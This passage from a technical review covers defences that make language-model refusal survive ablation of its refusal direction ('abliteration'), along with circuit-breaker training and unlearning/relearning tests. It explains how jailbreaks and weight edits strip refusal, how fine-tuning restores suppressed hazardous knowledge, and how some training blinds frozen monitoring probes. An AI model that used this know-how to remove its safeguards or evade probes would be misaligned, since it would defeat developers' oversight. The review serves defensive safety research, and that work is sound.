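The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small. Embedding-space adversarial training applies the same kind of disturbance to the vectors that represent the input tokens, before the first layer.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied each method to Llama 2 7B Chat, with the latent disturbance at layer 4. They expected the disturbance to spread refusal across more directions. To check, they computed the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along each principal component. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted refusals on 520 harmful prompts.

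| Model | First axis | Second axis | Both | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in two directions, but most of the change came from the second direction. If each direction's share of the difference is calculated from squared singular values, as is usual, the stable rank is one divided by the first direction's share, and it fell only from 2.0 to about 1.9.

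Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method left the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction. The evidence is thin, because the gap between 20.4% and 16.9% is 18 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of embedding-space training is much clearer. Ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three models, so there is no sign that refusal moved to other layers.

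### Ablating the direction during training

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse even while its refusal direction is removed. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* after studying jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Successful jailbreaks of several kinds shifted the model's activations against the refusal direction, and most stopped working when the researchers restored the activations along it. Removing the direction could therefore stand in for a jailbreak during training, using a small fraction of the computation needed to search for real ones.

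Every four training steps, their method recomputes the difference between each layer's mean activations on 32 harmful prompts and on 32 harmless ones. On harmful prompts, it subtracts that direction from the activations with a set probability and trains the model to write a refusal. On harmless prompts, it leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to give helpful answers. As in the two-layer network, blocking the mechanism the model relied on trains it to develop another.

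After ablation, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of harmful requests before the new training and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without ablation left the rates at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2% respectively, so ablation during training accounts for much of the improvement.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make two changes in their method, DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction in the original model and keep it fixed throughout training, and they ablate it at random. Each layer is selected with probability $p$, and each token within a selected layer is ablated with probability $p$, so $p = 0.5$ affects about a quarter of the activations. In some training examples, the refusal comes after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to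 stop partway through such an answer and refuse.

Their tests of different values of $p$ on Llama 3 8B give the clearest picture of refusal changing its location:

| $p$ | Harmful answers without the old direction | Harmful answers without the new direction | Refusal of harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
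| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, refusal had mostly moved to a new direction, which the usual method found easily. The model could refuse without the old direction but depended heavily on the new one. Refusal survived both ablations only at $p = 0.5$ and above. The highest values also made the model refuse far more harmless requests, so part of their apparent robustness comes from general caution.

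After DeepRefusal training, Llama 2 7B gave 0% harmful answers with the old refusal direction removed and 36.9% with the new one removed. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also moved refusal in Llama 2, even though it involved no ablation. After that training, Llama 2 gave 20.7% harmful answers without the old direction and 73.3% without the new one. In Llama 3 the figures were 70.8% and 83.5%, so the old direction still mattered a good deal. A developer who tested only the old direction would have judged the retrained Llama 2 much safer than it was.

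It is unclear whether the direction should stay fixed during training. Recomputing it worked better in Fel and colleagues' image classifier but worse for refusal, where Xie and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers after ablation was 0.2% with a fixed direction and 75.8% with a recomputed one. They report that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal. Ablating a direction that refusal doesn't depend on wouldn't train the model to refuse in another way. But the model trained with the recomputed direction also failed to return to refusing after harmful openings, which it had been trained on, so something else may have gone wrong.

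Yu and colleagues got good results with recomputation, but these may not carry over to other setups. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained eight models with Yu and colleagues' method and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. After ablation, the retrained models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the undefended models.

### What surviving one ablation can mean

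If a model still refuses after researchers ablate its newly estimated direction, refusal may be distributed, or it may depend on a single direction that the estimate missed. Xie and colleagues tried three other ways of constructing a direction on their Llama 3 model, and none led to more than 1.3% harmful answers. But *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which also tested a DeepRefusal version of Llama 3 8B, reports 16.0% harmful answers with the difference of means and 37.5% with a direction found by gradient descent.

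A model can also give few harmful answers because it refuses most requests, including harmless ones. After latent adversarial training, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003 under ablation, but Brugere and colleagues found that it refused 87% of harmless requests.

Differences between tests also affect the results. Three groups ablated Llama 3 8B after a later form of latent adversarial training, which aims the disturbance at producing harmful answers. Yu and colleagues found 45% harmful answers, compared with 53% for the original model. Coalson and Hong found 51.5%, compared with 92%, and Xie and colleagues found 91%, compared with 92.5%. The training seems to have helped a great deal in Coalson and Hong's test and hardly at all in Xie and colleagues' test, but the groups used different prompts and judges.

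Coalson and Hong trained a model to have redundant refusal directions, then removed several directions together. The training runs for up to ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, ablates it along with every direction from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without any of them. A control version ablates only the newest direction, so the model can go back to using an earlier one.

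Removing the ten directions cumulatively from Llama 3 8B steadily raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97% in the control, but only to 1% in the model trained without all the earlier directions. Removing a single direction would have shown little difference between the two models, even though the control depended almost entirely on the ten directions to refuse and the other model could refuse without any of them.

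The 1% does not prove that refusal has ten independent routes, because training had prepared the model for this test and one further direction would have been enough to pass it. Some evidence points to more than one direction. When Coalson and Hong used gradient descent to search the finished model for a single new direction, ablating it produced only 17% harmful answers. But the last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts. The researchers suggest that later rounds made refusal nonlinear, as repeated deletion did in Fel and colleagues' small networks.

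### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the text of the refusals instead of intervening on the activations. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights. They paired 4,289 harmful prompts with answers that first describe the topic in neutral terms, then refuse, and then explain why the request is unethical. They used supervised fine-tuning on a mix of these pairs and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

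Labunets found that more varied refusal openings raise the stable rank and make single-direction ablation less effective. The idea fits this finding because a description of phishing and one of shoplifting start with different words. The table shows the results after the researchers removed each model's own direction. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals after removal | MMLU points lost to removal | Coherent answers after removal |
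|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, standard | 20.7% | 0.7 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 92.7% | 4.6 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, standard | 15.1% | 1.6 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 90.9% | 0.5 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, standard | 13.6% | 1.3 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 96.7% | 5.2 | 96.2% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that training spread refusal over several dimensions and entangled it with the model's general abilities. If refusal is spread out, the model can still refuse after losing one direction because the others remain. Entanglement means that the direction also serves other functions, so removing it damages them. This explains the lower MMLU scores, but not why refusal survived. If entanglement were the only change, the model should have lost both refusal and general abilities.

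After the estimated direction was removed, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less general ability than its standard counterpart and still refused 90.9% of harmful requests, so robustness did not require refusal to be entangled with general ability. In the other two models, refusal may have been both dispersed and entangled. The difference of means may also have stopped representing refusal. The models now explain the topic of a harmful prompt, so the estimated direction may have captured whatever they use to write that explanation. Removing it would then hurt general ability and leave refusal mostly intact, even if refusal had not been dispersed.

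Removing several directions together, or adding the estimated direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts, would help decide between these explanations. The scoring is also weak because the judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted a neutral overview as a refusal even when the model never refused.

The paper's explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts stay further apart in the extended-refusal models after the direction is removed. But in Llama 2, removal reduced the distance between the two average activations from 112 to 83 in the standard model and from 75 to 61 in the extended one. The standard model ended with the larger distance, yet it refused far less. The scale of the activations may differ between the two models, but distance alone does not determine refusal.

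### When the separation itself disappears

All the methods so far train refusal to survive without the direction. INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, weakens the difference from which anyone would estimate it. Let $\hat r$ be the difference of means, scaled to unit length, and let each prompt's score be its activation's length along $\hat r$. The quantity to reduce is

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{s^2_{\text{harmful}} + s^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

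where $m$ is the average score of a group and $s^2$ its variance. With averages of 4 and 0 and variances of 1, $d$ is 8. Halving every activation leaves $d$ at 8, so the model can't cheat by shrinking its activations. It has to bring the averages together or spread the scores out.

Each step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes $\hat r$ from them, and updates a rank-32 adapter to lower $d$. Other loss terms keep the model refusing and answering the same prompts as before, and train it to refuse even when its reply starts by agreeing to help. Across eight models, the average harm score after ablation fell from 0.46 to 0.08.

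This has an obvious cost for oversight. A monitor that scores prompts along the refusal direction reads the same separation that INSEP removes. In fact, the loss amounts to training against a difference-of-means probe that is refitted on every batch. Brugere and colleagues measured what remained readable at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B:

| Measurement on new prompts | Before INSEP | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
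| Squared distance between the average activations | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUROC of a newly computed difference of means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUROC of a refitted linear probe | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The refitted probe (L2) still worked almost perfectly, although the new difference of means had dropped to chance accuracy. This is consistent with LEACE's theorem, because a small difference between the averages remained, and the probe can use that difference along directions in which the activations otherwise vary little.

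Brugere and colleagues report no test of a frozen probe from the original model (L1), and the papers on the other methods give no AUROC for one either. The table does limit how far apart a frozen difference-of-means probe could score the two groups on average. The gap between their average scores along any unit direction cannot exceed the distance between their average activations. That distance fell from about 2.25 to 0.22, so the average scores along the original direction were at most 0.22 apart after training, roughly a tenth of the old gap. An alarm threshold set between the old averages would separate the groups only if it happened to fall in this narrow gap and the scores varied very little. The AUROC could still be high if the spread had shrunk too, so someone would have to run the probe to find out.

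Training for redundancy seems to disrupt an old monitor much less. Coalson and Hong computed the first of their ten directions on the original Llama 3 8B. In the trained model, the activations still lined up with that direction more than twice as closely on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. However, two kinds of jailbreak cut activity along the first direction by more than half, but along three of the later directions by only 25% to 45%. A monitor that read several directions would probably work better against those jailbreaks than one that read only the first.

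The refitted probe that succeeded on INSEP may detect the topic of a request rather than the model's decision to refuse. A linear probe could already separate the two sets of prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, before any processing related to refusal. Ablating the refitted probe's direction after INSEP left the harm score at 0.04. A developer who wants to flag harmful requests could probably just retrain the probe. But its score of 0.999 is much weaker evidence that it can tell when the model is about to refuse, because the labels described the prompts and not the model's answers.

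Further fine-tuning can also undo the protection. After 100 steps on harmful examples, the INSEP version of Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.72, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.73. Brugere and colleagues did not measure whether harmful and harmless prompts had separated again along the old direction, so we don't know whether a monitor built before INSEP would start working again.

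## Circuit-breaker training, which reroutes harmful representations

The defences above try to keep a model refusing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced training that changes the activations a model computes on harmful text, so that a model tricked into starting a harmful answer soon writes meaningless text instead.

Circuit-breaker training is named after the electrical safety switch, not after a circuit mapped and cut inside the network. Zou and colleagues considered earlier attempts to find and remove harmful circuits insufficient. Their method compares whole activation vectors at chosen layers, without identifying any head, neuron or direction.

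### The two losses

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, refusals. Llama 3 would normally refuse the harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues also included harmful answers without the requests, which makes the model process the content without triggering a refusal.

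Let $h$ be the original model's activation at one layer and $h'$ the activation of the model in training on the same text. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is the cosine between them, with negative values counted as zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert}\right)$$

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 once the two activations are perpendicular. On the retain set, the loss is the distance $\lVert h - h' \rVert$, which keeps activations where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

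$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the value used for Llama 3, the weight on rerouting falls from 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rises from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of 32 and trained LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one GPU.

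They then tested the models on harmful requests, both directly and with nine kinds of attack:

| | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Harmful answers when the reply is forced to begin by agreeing | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Harmful answers when refusal directions are altered | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
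| Ordinary requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

Altering the refusal directions had little effect after circuit-breaker training, because a model that no longer refuses still can't easily complete the harmful answer. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one of six categories of harm at a time, each model was best protected against the category it was trained on, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against the others.

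The method also needs tuning for each model. Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models with the published default settings. The training had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose harm score after removing the refusal direction was 0.797, compared with 0.801 for the undefended model. On Mistral 7B, the harm score was very low, but only 62% of the answers were coherent. Searching over 100 configurations for Qwen raised a combined score for safety, answer quality and general knowledge from 0.46 to 0.76.

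### What rerouting does to an old probe

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and harmful text gives the activation $(3, 4)$. The activation $(-4, 3)$ is perpendicular to it, since $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$, so moving there brings the rerouting loss to zero. Moving to $(4, -3)$ does so equally well. Suppose also that harmless text gives $(0, 4)$ and the retain loss keeps it there. Two probes from the original model then give these scores:

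| Activation | Probe (0.6, 0.8) | Probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, (0, 4) | 3.2 | 0 |
| Harmful text before training, (3, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful text rerouted to (−4, 3) | 0 | −4 |
| Harmful text rerouted to (4, −3) | 0 | 4 |

Before training, both probes score harmful text above harmless text. The first probe points exactly along the original harmful activation, so its score for harmful text drops from 5 to 0 whichever perpendicular direction the new activation takes. It then ranks harmful text below harmless text. Depending on that direction, the second probe's score for harmful text either falls from 3 to −4, which also reverses its ranking, or rises to 4, which improves the probe. A refitted linear probe could separate harmful from harmless text in both cases.

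The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let $w$ be a probe of unit length at an angle $\theta$ to $h$, and let $h'$ be perpendicular to $h$. The part of $w$ that lies along $h$ adds nothing to the new score. The rest of $w$ has length $\sin\theta$, so

$$-\lVert h' \rVert \sin\theta \ \le\ w \cdot h' \ \le\ \lVert h' \rVert \sin\theta$$

For the probe $(1, 0)$, $\sin\theta$ is 0.8 and the length of $h'$ is 5, so the score can range from −4 to 4. A real probe is usually closer to this case than to the first one, because an activation encodes topic, grammar and much else besides the one property the probe measures. The loss does not determine where in this range the score ends up, and it does not limit the length of $h'$. It also allows activations more than 90 degrees from the original, such as $(-3, -4)$, which the first probe scores at −5.

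If training left harmful activations pointing in a direction unrelated to the probe's, the probe would usually score them near zero, before adding its bias. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Whether a score near zero raises an alarm depends on the threshold and on the scores of harmless text.

Because the retain loss keeps the representations of ordinary text close to where they were, a probe trained beforehand should raise few new false alarms on such text. The greater risk is that it misses harmful text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead trains against specific probes, so the developer at least knows which scores the training pushes down.

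### Which layers change

Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a few harmful answers and compared activations before and after circuit-breaker training. At layer 5, the activations hardly changed. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity to the original activations dropped sharply, often before the model wrote anything itself. The adapters also covered the first few layers, so training could have changed those layers too. When the researchers disguised a key word in one of the prompts, Mistral's activations shifted only after it began writing.

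The activations at layer 20 also often became much longer, although no term in the loss rewards length. By the inequality above, longer activations widen the range of scores an old probe could give.

The weights above layer 20 did not change, because they had no adapters. Restoring the original activations at the output of layer 20 for every token would make the remaining 11 layers produce exactly what they produced before training. The training therefore leaves intact the mechanisms in these layers that help write harmful answers, and changes the activations they receive.

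*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of circuit breaking as erasing all linearly encoded information about harmful examples. The refitted probe in the two-number example shows that perpendicular activations do not guarantee this. Evidence from a real model also suggests that information about whether the text is harmful remains easy to read from the activations.

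In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied the circuit-broken Llama 3 8B released by Zou and colleagues, using 2,400 examples from each of the circuit breaker and retain sets. At layer 20, the representations of the two sets formed clearly separate groups along the first two principal components. A new nonlinear probe classified tokens with 99.9% accuracy, and a probe trained on the last layer of the original model reached 99.7%.

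These accuracies probably overstate how well the probes would work on new text. The circuit-broken model had been trained to separate these same two sets. Bullwinkel and colleagues also split the data by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test data. The result shows that a new nonlinear probe (L3) can work after rerouting. The clear separation suggests that a refitted linear probe (L2) would work too, but the researchers did not report one.

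A new probe may also miss the same attacks as the circuit breaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied probes and circuit breakers that were both trained on single exchanges, and conversations that built up gradually to a harmful request could get past both. When the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, the probes generally classified fewer tokens of the same harmful answer as harmful. A developer who wants the probe to catch attacks that the circuit breaker misses should therefore train it on different examples.

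### Whether the harmful knowledge remains

Rerouting can also be used for unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used it to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test, fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Of the eight methods they compared, rerouting best balanced suppressing this knowledge with preserving other abilities.

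The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by changing the model's weights or activations. The most successful attempt raised accuracy to 66%. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, so the model probably didn't learn most of the answers afresh. But some runs used biology papers, which could have taught it something.

O'Brien and colleagues used a better control for this. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to dangerous biology filtered out. They then applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the ordinary data and fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its accuracy on the biology questions, while the filtered models did not improve. The answers evidently didn't come from the Wikipedia text, so the circuit-broken model must have kept most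 of its knowledge of dangerous biology.

A filtered model could still answer a biology question if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this. The training therefore seems to disrupt how a model processes the topic, whether the facts come from its weights or from the prompt. This is expected from a method that changes activations and has no term for removing facts.

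Fine-tuning can remove a circuit-broken model's refusal to help with harmful requests just as easily. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps, in the same test they used on INSEP, and it reached a harm score of 0.705, close to the undefended model's.

The rerouting loss applies only during circuit-breaker training. Later fine-tuning has no term that keeps harmful activations away from their old positions, so it can undo the rerouting whenever that reduces the new loss. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, make a similar argument about defences against harmful fine-tuning in general. They tested six other defences on four models, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful after three epochs of harmful fine-tuning than at release.

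None of these papers reports whether the activations returned to their original positions when the behaviour came back. Such a return seems plausible in models trained with the original recipe, because the layers above 20 still work with the original activations. A probe fitted before circuit-breaker training might then start working again, while one fitted afterwards might stop. The Wikipedia result is a particular concern for developers who rely on the newer probe, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text could make that probe outdated.

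### The missing test of frozen and refitted probes

No published study appears to have trained a harmfulness probe on a model, applied circuit breaking, and then compared the frozen probe with a refitted one. Zou and colleagues came close, training probes on the original models and using them to stop harmful answers as an alternative to circuit breaking. On Llama 3, the average rate of harmful answers over five tests fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a nonlinear probe, and 3.1% with circuit breaking. They suggested combining the two methods but did not report how the probes performed on the circuit-broken model.

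A direct test would start with linear and nonlinear probes trained on the original model at layers including 5, 10, 20 and the last. Researchers would then run both the original and circuit-broken models on the same harmful and harmless answers. If each model wrote its own answers, the circuit-broken one would often produce meaningless text, and a probe might detect that instead of harm. The test answers should also come from outside the circuit breaker and retain sets, and cover some kinds of harm that the training left out.

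The researchers would run the frozen probes first, then refit them on the circuit-broken model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) made a similar comparison during reinforcement learning on coding. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half the loss, but the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from a rotated direction and how much from missing information.

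AUROC alone would not be enough. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes updates after which refitting the probe changed AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, even though the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. A test on a circuit-broken model should therefore also report the shares of harmful and harmless text that trigger an alarm at the original threshold. An AUROC well below 0.5 would show that rerouting had reversed the probe's ranking, as in the two-number example.

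Researchers would need to repeat the circuit-breaker training with several random seeds, because different runs could move harmful activations to different places. A control model trained for the same number of steps with only the retain loss would show how much of the damage to the probe came from rerouting. They should also fine-tune the circuit-broken model on harmless text and rerun both sets of probes to see whether the old probes recover as the rerouting wears off.

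## Unlearning, and what relearning shows about where knowledge remains

The circuit-broken model could answer biology questions again after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, so it had evidently kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Other unlearning methods raise the same doubt, because developers usually judge them by the model's score on questions about the facts to be removed. A low score can mean that training removed the information from the weights, or that the information is still there and training only stopped it from reaching the output. In the second case, later fine-tuning may restore the answers.

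### Removal and blocking

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and the model had learned that year instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the resulting weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$, and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal is complete when

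$$I(U(\theta),\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

A model with two weights, $r$ and $f$, shows how blocking a fact differs from removing it. Its output on one question is $r + f$, where 1 means that it gives the right answer and 0 means that it has no preference. Ordinary training sets both weights to 0.5. Unlearning that updates only $f$ can bring the output to 0 by lowering $f$ to −0.5. The model no longer gives the answer, but $r$ is still 0.5, so resetting $f$ to 0 restores the output to 0.5, half its original value. Setting both weights to 0 would have given the same output as the unlearning did, but it would also have removed the fact.

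Nobody can compute the mutual information for a network with billions of weights. Researchers instead retrain the unlearned model and see what comes back.

### Two relearning tests

The simplest relearning test retrains the model on the forgotten facts themselves and counts the steps until its accuracy returns. Lo and colleagues did this with their pruned models. A quick return may mean that the knowledge was still there, but the training data contain the answers, so the model may also have learned them afresh. Deeb and Roger point out that the count has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, we can't tell whether a model without the information would have needed 50 steps or 500. Some defences also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which raises the count without removing any knowledge.

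One test of unlearning is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether others return. Researchers choose facts such that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, and divide them at random into two sets, T and V. They unlearn both sets, retrain on T alone, and test on V. The answers to V appear nowhere in the retraining data, so if the model can give them again, they must have remained in its weights after unlearning. The test works because unlearning usually hides both sets in the same way, and retraining on T undoes the hiding for both.

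Deeb and Roger ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tried three ways of unlearning. One raises the loss on the forgotten text while lowering it on other text. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on the forgotten text. The last trains the model on wrong answers. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

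For knowledge from pretraining, including hazardous science and the dates of historical events, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The rate isn't adjusted for guessing, which scores 25% on questions with four choices. If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 62%, so it has still regained 81% of the original's lead over guessing. With RMU, the model recovered the dates even after unlearning so harsh that its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%.

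The results differed for made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, so accuracy was at most 10 points above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to distrust evaluations that teach a model new facts and then unlearn them. The birthdays also provided a check on the test, because a model that had never learned them scored no more than 31.2% on V after training on T.

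A low recovery rate does not prove that unlearning removed the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in T might recover those facts without recovering the ones in V. Deeb and Roger tried to create a case where recovery would be hard. They taught a model birthdays while the upper half of its layers was frozen, then unlearned some of them while the lower half was frozen, so the information had to remain in the lower half. The model also had to keep other birthdays, so unlearning had to hide the facts person by person. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back up to 83%. Facts hidden in natural cases might still be harder to recover.

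The test also doesn't work for skills, because practice on some coding problems teaches a model to solve others. The same problem would arise with induction, which Chen and colleagues compared with WMDP-Bio.

Probes can miss hidden knowledge too. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract the information. A fact in the weights may not show up in the activations until some prompt or further training makes it accessible. A monitor for hazardous knowledge could therefore stop detecting it after unlearning, even though the model can still use it.

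### Editing where a model looks a fact up

If unlearning tends to block knowledge from reaching the output, it might work better when applied to the components that supply the knowledge. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Earlier work had divided factual recall into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream, a stage Guo and colleagues call fact lookup. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the sport and turn it into the next word.

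Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, which Guo and colleagues call output tracing, tend to find components in the extraction stage. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes after every layer to identify an athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup components.

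This doesn't work for CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. Instead, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that directly changed the answer's logit, and then to find the MLPs that most affected those components.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components to forget a fact or replace it with a false one, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters. In one task, the models had to forget that basketball players play basketball:

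| Components trained | Correct sport, original wording | Correct sport, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing (output) | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching (output) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Unlearning with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, seemed to work perfectly until the question format changed. Training had stopped the model from expressing the fact in one way but not in others. The lookup edit was much more robust to the change in format, but it beat training the whole model by less than 9 points.

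In another task, Guo and colleagues edited models to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. They also trained new probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited and applied them to the edited ones. In the early layers of models edited by output tracing, these probes identified the original sport almost perfectly even though the models now output a different one, which is direct evidence of blocking. A refitted probe (L2) can therefore detect a model's old answer instead of the one it will now give.

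Results in the paper's appendix limit the claim. In the same relearning test, training the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs was competitive with training the lookup MLPs. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, all versions regained full accuracy, but the facts were not independent, since learning that half the players play basketball suggests that the rest do too. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7%, and the choice of components made little difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that retraining was too weak a test on this dataset.

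The relearning evidence therefore comes from one task about athletes. It supports the claim that output tracing is a poor guide to unlearning, but gives weaker support to the claim that a developer needs to find the lookup stage. The multiple-choice results more consistently favour the lookup stage.

### Why causal localization need not show where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already questioned output tracing as a guide to editing. They studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J recalled correctly. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", then restores the clean activations at a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The editing method ROME makes a rank-one update to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Its developers had chosen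 to edit layer 6 because tracing effects were, on average, largest in early layers.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that there was little variation in edit success to explain. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These results also show that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The residual stream adds the layers' outputs together, so a large new output from one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer supplied. The fact may still be in the other layer's weights.

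Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. On this task, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

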